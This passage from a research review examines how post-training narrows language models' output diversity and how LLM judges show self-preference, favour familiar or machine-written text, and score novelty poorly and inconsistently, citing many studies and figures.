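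where the expectation E is over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. A larger β keeps the model closer to its base.

To find the best π, write the KL divergence as the expected value of log π − log π_ref. The whole objective then equals

−β E[log π(y | x) − log(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). It is therefore greatest when the two distributions are the same. Substituting the biased reward turns the factor exp(α log π_ref/β) into π_ref raised to the power α/β, which gives

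π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which has the same effect on equally good answers as lowering the temperature. Suppose the three library proposals are equally good, with α at 0.2 and β at 0.1. The exponent is then 3. Cubing the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum, 0.244, gives new probabilities of 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The keys proposal has gone from one answer in ten to one in 244, even though it is as good as the other two. If α were zero, the probabilities would stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

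A better proposal can still overcome the bias, but it must be better by a larger margin. The bias triples the quality advantage that the keys proposal needs to become as likely as the gaming evening. Without the bias, that advantage is β ln 6, or about 0.18.

### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave 0.46 to 0.49. In four preference datasets, base models also gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's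 preferences, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and the estimate of α would then include a preference for helpfulness as part of the bias. Length could have a similar effect, because longer answers often have lower average surprise and may also be more helpful.

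The estimate also doesn't match the formula, which uses the probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, α has to be divided by the number of tokens. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7 if applied directly, but only about 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens, which would hardly change the probabilities of the three library proposals. The regression is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but it doesn't show that this preference is strong enough to cause the narrowing seen in finished assistants.

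Preference data can't be the whole explanation. Olmo's Think version lost 62% of its diversity before any training on preference pairs, and preference training accounts for only about a third of the Instruct version's total loss. Raters' taste might still have had an indirect influence, through the training of the models that supplied the examples. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this.

### Small preferences become large ones

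Preference training can also narrow a model's answers when raters have no typicality bias. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a homework club to a gaming evening, and the base model considers both equally likely. In the usual reward model, this majority corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained model will choose the homework club 88% of the time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that, in general, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Even a training algorithm that works perfectly will therefore produce a narrow model if β is small.

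Researchers disagree about how to describe the cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of expected reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts its effect. The two views are easier to reconcile if the penalty is treated as two parts, one that rewards variety and one that rewards answers to which the base model assigns high probability. The penalty as a whole limits the loss of variety, but its second part still favours typical answers.

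In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this kind of amplification by training models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. That side came to dominate the models' answers, even on topics absent from the training and in free-form responses. More training steps or a weaker penalty strengthened the effect. Both imitation and preference training produced it.

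The models also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. This might help explain why Claude so often failed to argue against fashionable strategies in the business-advice pilot, though the pilot didn't investigate the reason. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training data, so their experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how strongly it affects commercial assistants.

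Preference training doesn't always reduce useful variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted only differences that matter for the task, and found that this variety held steady or sometimes rose when a Llama assistant was trained further. But the assistant had already been through post-training, so it may have lost much of its variety earlier.

### Checkable answers

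When a model is rewarded for a correct sum or a program that passes its tests, raters' taste has no direct influence. Even so, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training often makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts will. One reason may be that equal rewards don't help rare solutions. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two correct answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, so an unusual method remains unusual however good it is.

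How much diversity a model loses when trained on checkable answers depends on the task and on the model's earlier training. The RL-Zero models, which went straight from text prediction to this kind of training, kept 93% of their diversity overall. But in the Instruct version, the same stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems. There is therefore good evidence that training on checkable answers narrows a model's output in mathematics and code. It is less likely to explain conventional business plans, because they have no answer key and the RL-Zero models kept almost all their diversity in stories, although those stories were no better than the base model's.

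### Shared data and other models' outputs

None of these mechanisms explains why different companies' models agree, unless the companies start from similar data or preferences. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assume this similarity but don't test for it.

The best clue comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which collected 20,000 stories from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts as short as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and the name "Elias". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels, and the eleven words were also rare in the web text used to train Olmo 3.

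This suggests that training does more than exaggerate human habits, because people don't habitually write about lighthouse keepers named Elias. However, Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished assistants, so they can't rule out that a base model would also favour them after such a short prompt. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the imitation set, 8.0% in the preference set and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning set. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that all four developers used some of the same preference data, but they could inspect only Olmo's.

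Training on other models' outputs could also spread the same habits, and the mechanism is clearer. If a teacher model gives an answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 outputs won't include it. A student model trained only on that sample would then have no example of the answer to copy. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeated training on generated data removed rare cases in this way. The steep loss in Olmo's Think version is consistent with this effect but could have other causes. If several companies train their models on outputs from the same few teachers, those models would also become more alike, but testing this would require training records that most companies keep private.

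## Do LLM judges prefer what is familiar?

A model that generates a narrow range of proposals does less harm if the judge can pick out the unusual ones. LLM judges usually stand in for human reviewers, and many were trained on human preferences, so human experts are a natural baseline. If experts also give unusual proposals lower scores, a judge that does the same may only be reproducing that tendency.

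### How human experts rate novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied whether human judges prefer familiar proposals, using a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished scientists to evaluate 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. Each scientist was randomly assigned 15 proposals, for 2,130 scores in total. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or how others had scored it.

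To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then ranked the proposals by the share of keyword pairs in each that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science papers. After adjustment for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features, the fitted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate uses 689 of the scores, because the researchers had full author information only for proposals from within the university.

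However, the experts' scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and most of the overall fall came from the most novel fifth. Times Higher Education reported that ideas with little novelty also scored poorly.

Boudreau and colleagues attribute the penalty for novelty to bounded rationality, the limits on what people can take in and work out. Experts interpret a proposal through mental models built on existing research, and those models can fail when the proposal departs too far from that research. Self-interest explains the results less well. Evaluators protecting their own work should have been hardest on novel proposals close to their field, but the penalty didn't depend on this closeness. Evaluators also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so the low scores weren't just a sign of greater uncertainty.

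The study cannot show that the penalty was undeserved, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, and nobody knows which of the 150 ideas would have worked. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case some or all of the penalty was deserved.

Later work on journals found the opposite pattern. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. It scored novelty from the most unusual pairings of journals in each manuscript's reference list and conventionality from the middling pairings, so a paper with a few unusual pairings among mostly familiar ones could score high on both. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, while the most conventional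 fifth were accepted 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. At *Cell*, however, conventional papers did worse.

The two results are compatible if reviewers treat finished work differently from plans. Unlike a proposal, a manuscript contains results that can persuade a sceptical reviewer. Misha Teplitskiy, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), says novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage earlier in the process.

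Funders also appear to disfavour risky and novel work. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 renewal cycles of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Riskier projects were renewed markedly less often, and the penalty tended to be larger for more novel research. UNU-MERIT (2021) reports that in a Swiss funding programme, researchers with a record of novel work were less likely to win grants. A plan for teenagers at a library is more like a grant proposal than a finished paper, so the human baseline for judging such plans probably includes some bias against the most unusual ones.

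### Predictable text and self-preference

Research on familiarity bias in LLM judges grew out of the complaint that they favour their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues measured this self-preference with 33,000 chatbot conversations in which a person had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

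A judge's own text is easy for it to predict, so a judge that prefers predictable text in general would also appear to prefer its own. Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models, and four favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written that answer itself. The judgements of later Llama models also tracked predictability more closely than people's did.

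The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its probabilities weren't available. Human votes may also be noisier than a model's choices. If predictable answers are better on average, that noise would make the votes follow predictability less closely, and an unbiased judge would look biased by comparison.

Predictability also leaves much of judges' behaviour unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer in two different languages and found that most judges favoured English. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, unfamiliarity with the other language explained only part of this preference. The correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still leaned toward English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

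In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from other models in their own family, a wider form of self-preference. One judge from each of four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers.

A Qwen judge may often pick Qwen's answers because it is biased or because the answers are good. Awuni and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how different judges assessed the same model's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lift was positive for all four model families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for blind human ratings of the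 same answers didn't reduce the effect.

These figures may understate the preference. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted each reversal as a tie. This cancels position bias but also dilutes any measured preference for a family.

Answers from a judge's own model family were more predictable to it, with a surprise score of 0.69 against 1.38 for answers from other families. In a regression with controls for quality, style and length, a candidate's odds of winning were about 1.35 times as high when the judge came from the same family. When the regression also controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, this ratio fell to about 1.12. In log-odds, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

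Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of regression, adding a variable that predicts the outcome can shift the other coefficients even if that variable is unrelated to family. A third factor, such as a family's habitual way of organising an answer, might also make the text both easier for a related judge to predict and more likely to be preferred. Familiarity may even correlate with real quality that the controls missed. A causal test would have to change an answer's predictability without changing its quality.

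### Stories by people and by models

Creative writing is a harder test for LLM judges because unpredictability can make a story better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 that five recent models wrote for similar prompts. Its raters, 115 people and one LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B), scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told which ones people had written.

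The human raters saw little difference. They scored the models' stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge scored the models' stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every machine-written story a perfect 5. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the five models that wrote the stories was, so it was favouring machine writing in general.

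Predictability could explain the judge's preference for machine-written stories, but the evidence is mixed. Across all 200 stories, the judge's scores for every quality, even surprise, tended to be lower when perplexity was higher, meaning the text was less predictable. The machine-written stories alone did not show this pattern. All of them received top marks on six qualities, so no correlation could be calculated, and on the rest, scores had a very weak tendency to rise with perplexity. Among the human stories, the judge did tend to score the more predictable ones higher, but so did human raters. The judge may therefore be responding to some other feature that separates machine prose from human prose.

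The human ratings in this comparison are also unreliable. Each story had only about two on average. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian, and Gemini had translated the human-written ones. Since 91% of raters were native Italian speakers, many may have read those stories in a model's wording, which would have hidden some of the difference the judge detected.

### Judges followed through training

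All of these judges were finished models. If post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable, it might also train the model to favour predictable writing by others. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Each of the seven copies wrote twenty very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

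Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers used next-token probabilities instead of asking for written verdicts. They showed a judge two stories, A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged these over both orders of the stories.

Each judge first took a competence check, in which it had to favour an intact story over its scrambled words in at least 80% of 60 pairs. The main measurement was then a regression:

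p_x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

Here p_x is the probability that the judge picks story x over story y. The term with c accounts for any preference for longer or shorter stories. A negative b means that the judge tends to prefer the more predictable of two stories of equal length. For example, if b is −0.057, being 0.4 nats per token more predictable than its rival raises a story's chance of being picked by about 2.3 percentage points.

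The table gives the results for each stage as a writer and as a judge. The second column shows how surprising each stage's stories were under the other family's base model. The next two columns show how often the judge chose the intact story in the competence check, first when asked which story was "better" and then when asked which was "more creative". The last column gives b for the "better" question.

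| Stage | Surprise of its stories | Intact chosen, "better" | Intact chosen, "more creative" | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | 100% | 95% | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 imitation | 9.2% lower | 97% | 47% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 preference | 7.0% lower | 98% | 47% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | 98% | 48% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | 97% | 88% | +0.024 |
| Zephyr imitation | 24.9% lower | 88% | 13% | +0.023 |
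| Zephyr preference (final) | 24.0% lower | 98% | 40% | +0.076 |

Both families' writing became more predictable, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr, but their judging barely changed. OLMo-2's b went from −0.057 to −0.069, which raises the predictable story's chances in a typical pair by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's b moved in the opposite direction.

Ten prompts may be too few to detect a real change, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large it might be. Their one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase in preference for the predictable story is 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most. The OLMo-2 base model's preference was only about 2.5 points in an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

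When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed the competence check that both base models had passed. Zephyr's imitation-stage judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, the opposite of preferring the familiar. It may have treated "creative" as meaning "unusual" and ignored whether the text made sense. Most of the other trained judges chose whichever text was in a particular position.

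Every pair set a story from one training stage against a story from another, and later stages write more predictably. A judge that favours predictable stories therefore looks almost the same as one that favours later-stage stories, and more data from the same design would not fix this. When the researchers adjusted for stage, the estimates for two of OLMo-2's trained judges changed sign. They report only that they detected no drift toward predictable writing, and make no claim about whether any judge prefers predictable or unpredictable stories.

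To fix this, the two researchers tried to produce pairs of stories from one model, Zephyr, that differed in predictability but not in quality. Instructing Zephyr to write something improbable had no measurable effect on predictability. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable, but in one of them a map shows a river that, according to the next line, vanished centuries ago. Choosing the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories gave two good stories and two incoherent ones. Reading blind, the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. They never ran a judge on these pairs, because a judge that favoured the predictable stories might have been correctly choosing the better ones.

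### Taste and exposure

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wataoka and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues measured how much finished judges favour familiar text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured whether further training increases that preference. A judge could already have the preference as a base model, since learning to predict text may be enough to create it. OLMo-2's results fit this account, because its base model leaned toward predictable stories and the lean was statistically distinguishable from zero only at that stage. Zephyr's base model showed no such lean, so the account may not hold for every model family.

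A judge's bias towards its own family's writing can also grow while its preference for predictable text stays the same. Suppose a judge gives an extra six percentage points for each nat of predictability. If training makes its family's prose more predictable to it, widening the gap with a person's prose from 0.2 to 0.7 nats, the family's advantage rises from 1.2 to 4.2 points. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training does make each family's writing more familiar to that family's trained model. But their judges read only the other family's stories, so the experiment couldn't detect any resulting favouritism. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference against the verdicts of other models, finds that a judge's post-training data can influence how much it favours its own answers.

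The training study's findings may not generalise to the judges that companies use. Its models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and its stories ran to at most 220 tokens, with some cut off mid-sentence. Its judges were also poor at noticing when a story answered a different prompt, a skill any judge of proposals needs. The main experiment had no human quality ratings, so it can't show whether a judge's preference was excessive.

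For the library, the main gap in the evidence is that all these LLM studies measure how familiar the wording is, whereas the grant experiment measured how familiar the combination of ideas was. If one model drafts all twenty proposals in similar prose, a preference for predictable wording may have little effect on how the Friday-night plan is judged. The plan is at greater risk if a librarian writes it herself and a model writes the other nineteen, because the judge could then mark it down for its style alone.

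## How well do LLM judges recognise novelty?

If the library's rubric includes originality, the Friday-night plan should get credit for being unusual. That helps only if the judge can tell an unusual proposal from an ordinary one, and LLM judges do this poorly. They are conservative in that they rarely give the highest novelty scores to the ideas that deserve them, but most of their errors are of other kinds. They also avoid the lowest scores, overrate the novelty of machine-written ideas, and often change a verdict when someone rewords the prompt.

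### Scores near the middle

The clearest evidence of middle-score bias comes from RINoBench, which has 1,381 research ideas with novelty scores based on expert reviews. *Is this Idea Novel?* describes how the benchmark was built from 6,410 papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a machine learning conference. About three reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. The benchmark's creators dropped papers whose reviewers differed by more than one point, averaged the remaining scores and sorted the averages into five levels. At level 1, every aspect of the idea already exists. Level 3 includes new combinations and incremental updates, and level 5 covers highly innovative ideas. A language model condensed each paper into a short statement of its problem, aim and method.

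Schopf and colleagues had six frontier models score the 277 ideas in the benchmark's test set. They measured accuracy with F1, which is high for a given level only if the judge finds most of the ideas at that level and is usually right when it gives that score. Macro-F1 is the average over the five levels, so the rare extreme levels count as much as the middle ones. The table below compares two of the models with two baselines, which are calculated from the number of test ideas at each level (15, 60, 87, 81 and 34). The last row shows a repaired judge, explained further down.

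| Judge | F1 at 1 | F1 at 2 | F1 at 3 | F1 at 4 | F1 at 5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 41.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Always answers 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Guesses at random | 8.5 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, repaired | 18.2 | 19.8 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 25.2 |

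Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.5 gave a correct rating of 1 or 5 on the five-level novelty scale. All six models had a lower macro-F1 than random guessing, and GPT-5.4 did barely better at level 3 than a judge that always answers 3. Schopf and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro as an exception that sometimes uses the extreme ratings, but its published F1 scores for the five levels don't average to its published macro-F1. Shifting the scores by one column would remove the discrepancy, and Gemini would then also have zeros at levels 1 and 5.

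The models look better on average error. They miss by 0.8 to 1.0 points, which beats random guessing (about 1.4) but is about the same as always answering 3 (0.86).

The models' written reasons matched the experts' much more closely than their scores did. GPT-5.4's justifications included 75.8% of the experts' points about what was already known and 67.8% of their points about what was new, and few of its claims lacked support in the material. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models can identify more about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect.

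Another explanation is that the models list the right considerations but can't weigh them. GPT-5.4 also made many well-supported points that the experts hadn't made, and a long list is likely to include most of what an expert would mention. Deciding which overlaps with earlier work are fatal and which are trivial is a different skill. The judges also saw only a summary, whereas the reviewers had read the full paper. The review form asked reviewers about novelty and significance together, so some of the disagreement may be about significance.

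The bias helped unoriginal ideas too. In the first tests on RINoBench, none of the seven models identified any of the 15 least novel ideas. Llama-3.3-70B's results were almost the same as those of a judge that always answers 4 ("novel").

### Think-Probe-Respond

Schopf and colleagues tried to extract the models' knowledge with a method called Think-Probe-Respond. In the first step, the model reads the idea, the related work and an unnumbered description of each novelty level, then reasons in writing. They leave out the numbers to try to stop the model from choosing a safe one early.

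The researchers stop the model at the last token of its reasoning and copy its hidden state, the long list of numbers it has computed internally at that point. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then predicts the novelty level from these numbers. The researchers train this classifier on ideas with known scores and leave the language model unchanged. They then add the description of the predicted level to the model's text, and the model continues by writing a justification for that level.

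Across nine open models, this method beat the best competing method by an average of 22.3%. The competitors included prompts with examples and fine-tuning on the same benchmark. The repaired judges also gave extreme scores more often, except for the three Qwen3 models, which still never correctly gave a 1. Yet the repaired judges' macro-F1 ranged only from 20.0 to 25.2, where random guessing scores 18.5 and a perfect judge scores 100. Outsiders also can't apply the method to commercial models whose developers keep the hidden states private.

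The results only modestly support the idea that the model computes the right score but does not output it. The classifier averaged 20.0 across the nine models when applied at the first token of reasoning, before the model had written any comparisons, and 22.3 at the last token. The reasoning seems to add useful information, but even at its end the classifier was less than 4 points better than random guessing. With only 15 test ideas at the lowest level, a few lucky predictions could account for part of the difference.

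Human reviewers disagree about novelty too, so no judge could match all of them. *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 182 ICLR papers and found that two reviewers reached the same conclusion about novelty 62.8% of the time. The paper also presents a system that finds the 20 most relevant earlier papers, summarises how they relate to one another, and checks each claimed contribution against them. This system agreed with reviewers 75.3% of the time. It overstated novelty in 16.3% of cases and understated it in 3.0%, whereas human reviewers who disagreed with a colleague more often understated it.

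This is the best result for LLM judges of novelty, but the researchers designed their prompts using the same 182 papers. The system also ran on GPT-4.1, the model that rewrote the human comments into the reference assessments and decided whether the system's assessments agreed with them. This may have favoured the system's own way of arguing.

### Overrated questions

Asking a judge which idea is more novel avoids the problem of middle scores. In such comparisons, LLM judges often favour machine-written ideas that experts rank lower. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studies this with research questions, which are easier to assess than full proposals because nobody has to decide whether a method will work. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent, well-cited computer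 science papers. For a sample of 50, human checkers confirmed that the paper addresses the question.

Six models each received the earlier work behind a published question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on non-obviousness, originality and how well it addressed a gap in the literature. They first scored each question alone, then scored the published question and a model's five side by side. A model won if its best question scored higher than the published one. The table gives the win rates of GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six, with ties in brackets. In the last column, a win requires both judges to agree.

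| Criterion and setting | Gemini judge | DeepSeek judge | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness, alone | 44.5% (48.4%) | 43.3% (49.1%) | 27.2% (59.1%) |
| Non-obviousness, side by side | 79.3% (12.4%) | 53.3% (39.2%) | 49.1% (36.8%) |
| Originality, alone | 56.1% (33.8%) | 56.7% (39.7%) | 38.4% (44.3%) |
| Originality, side by side | 74.0% (17.6%) | 51.4% (39.9%) | 46.0% (37.8%) |
| Gap addressing, alone | 64.8% (34.9%) | 74.5% (25.3%) | 53.2% (45.7%) |
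| Gap addressing, side by side | 88.9% (9.1%) | 71.1% (27.0%) | 63.4% (33.1%) |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that side-by-side scoring amplifies the preference for machine-written questions. That is clearly true of Gemini, but DeepSeek's win rates fell slightly on two of the three criteria. Weaker models also did much worse. Even in side-by-side scoring, both judges preferred Qwen3-30B's best question to the published one on non-obviousness only 20.4% of the time.

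These win rates don't prove that the judges are biased, because each model had five attempts against one. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, the best of the five would win 83% of the time.

The stronger evidence comes from two experts who compared 50 pairs, each with a published question and GPT-5.5's best question, without knowing which was which. The first expert found the published question less obvious in 78% of pairs and the second in 56%, while the LLM judges Gemini and DeepSeek chose it in only 8% and 18%. The two experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, but an expert and a judge agreed on only 22% to 40%. If the judges' own scores determined which of the five questions was "best", the judges were bound to rate it highly, but this wouldn't explain why the experts preferred the published question. A taste for machine-written wording wouldn't explain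 the disagreement either, because language models had phrased both questions.

The experts complained that GPT-5.5's questions were narrow. A narrow question might ask whether a particular method still works on a second dataset, while a broader one might ask why methods of that kind fail. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges to score how closely each question was tied to a single earlier paper, dataset or measure, from 0 (broad) to 3 (narrow). The published questions averaged 0.47, while GPT-5.5 averaged 1.17 even when only its broadest question was counted.

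On the 50 pairs, the judges found the published question broader 82% and 90% of the time, so they could recognise narrowness when asked about it, but they didn't seem to count it against novelty. A measure of text similarity would have missed the problem, because the published questions were closer in meaning to the earlier papers than the models' questions were.

When the researchers removed restrictive instructions from Gemini's prompt, its questions became as broad as the published ones by this measure when scored alone. But the Gemini judge gave them lower scores, down from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. The experts still preferred the published questions, in 62% and 56% of pairs, so narrowness explains only part of their preference. Expert opinion isn't conclusive either, since ratings can change after someone carries out the idea.

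### Verdicts that change with the prompt

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that both kinds of error are often inconsistent, which makes them harder to correct. They collected two groups of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In the novel group, most reviewers had praised a paper's originality, none had disputed it, and the paper's overall rating was in the top tenth of its area. The less novel group met the opposite conditions. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in one attempt, without access to the literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the papers in the novel group.

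Six judges from the Claude and GPT families assessed the ideas one at a time and in pairs. Each verdict on a pair combined six calls, three for each order of the two ideas. The researchers then changed one feature of the set-up at a time.

One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. When the prompt left this out and just asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points on pairs that contained a machine-written idea, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. These changes show instability even if the researchers' labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct. The instability partly reflects indecision, since an even split among the six calls for each pair was a tie, and ties counted as errors.

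On pairs of human ideas, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points from the same change, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 21. Someone who tested both on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the more stable judge, but Claude Opus 4.6 was more stable on machine-written ideas. The wording of the prompt can also change which of two idea-generating systems looks better. In comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, rewording the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of verdicts on average.

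When the ideas included machine-written ones, every judge did better with the prompt that mentioned reviewers than with the standard prompt, which defined novelty in detail. Mentioning reviewers may lead the judge to predict what an expert would say instead of applying its default standard. If so, part of the problem is how people ask for the judgement.

Neither related papers nor more reasoning helped the judges much. Giving the judge five abstracts of related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. The researchers examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but rated it as not novel after seeing a separate paper on each concept. In another, it had correctly classed an idea as a broad combination of known parts, but then rated it as new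 because none of the supplied papers contained it. Reducing reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. Two systems built specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

However, the judges did better than guessing on single human ideas with the standard prompt. Their macro-F1 on a yes-or-no question ranged from 60.7 to 80.5, where guessing would give about 50. This test is much easier than RINoBench because it leaves out everything between the extremes. The novel papers were also the highly rated ones, so a judge could do well by recognising general quality rather than novelty.

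To check the assumption about machine-written ideas, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of either idea. In 25 of them, Claude Opus 4.6 had disagreed with the researchers' label. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the machine-written ideas novel. One expert's view of pairs selected in this way can't show how often judges are wrong, but it suggests that the disputed verdicts were real errors, most of which involved overrating an ordinary idea.

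### Style and substance

Presentation can also affect a judge's scores. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims, confident language or an emphasis on novelty. Others changed the content by removing the substance, introducing a logical flaw or adding detail. Human annotators found that about nine in ten of the style changes they checked preserved the content.

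On average, four general-purpose open models scored the version with more substance higher only 50.4% of the time. They scored a plain, sound version above a weak but persuasively presented one 55.4% of the time. Results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B almost always failed, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B chose the sound version in about 90% of the second kind of comparison. Ties counted as failures here too, so a low score may reflect tied marks rather than a preference for persuasive presentation.

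Changes in style had a limited effect on which ideas were shortlisted, altering 4.6% of a top five and 15.9% of a top thirty. They affected scores for clarity and feasibility more than scores for novelty. Not all of the effect on scores is bias, since a reader might reasonably give a clearer text a higher clarity score.

Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style made little difference. The researchers got better results with a small trained model that identifies the style of each text and warns the judge about it. With these warnings, the judges favoured the sound version over the persuasive one 89.9% of the time, but scores for the same content still varied with style almost as much as before.

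Style doesn't explain all the judges' errors. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote human- and machine-written ideas as plans in the same format, the judges' verdicts became even less stable.

### LLMs as peer reviewers

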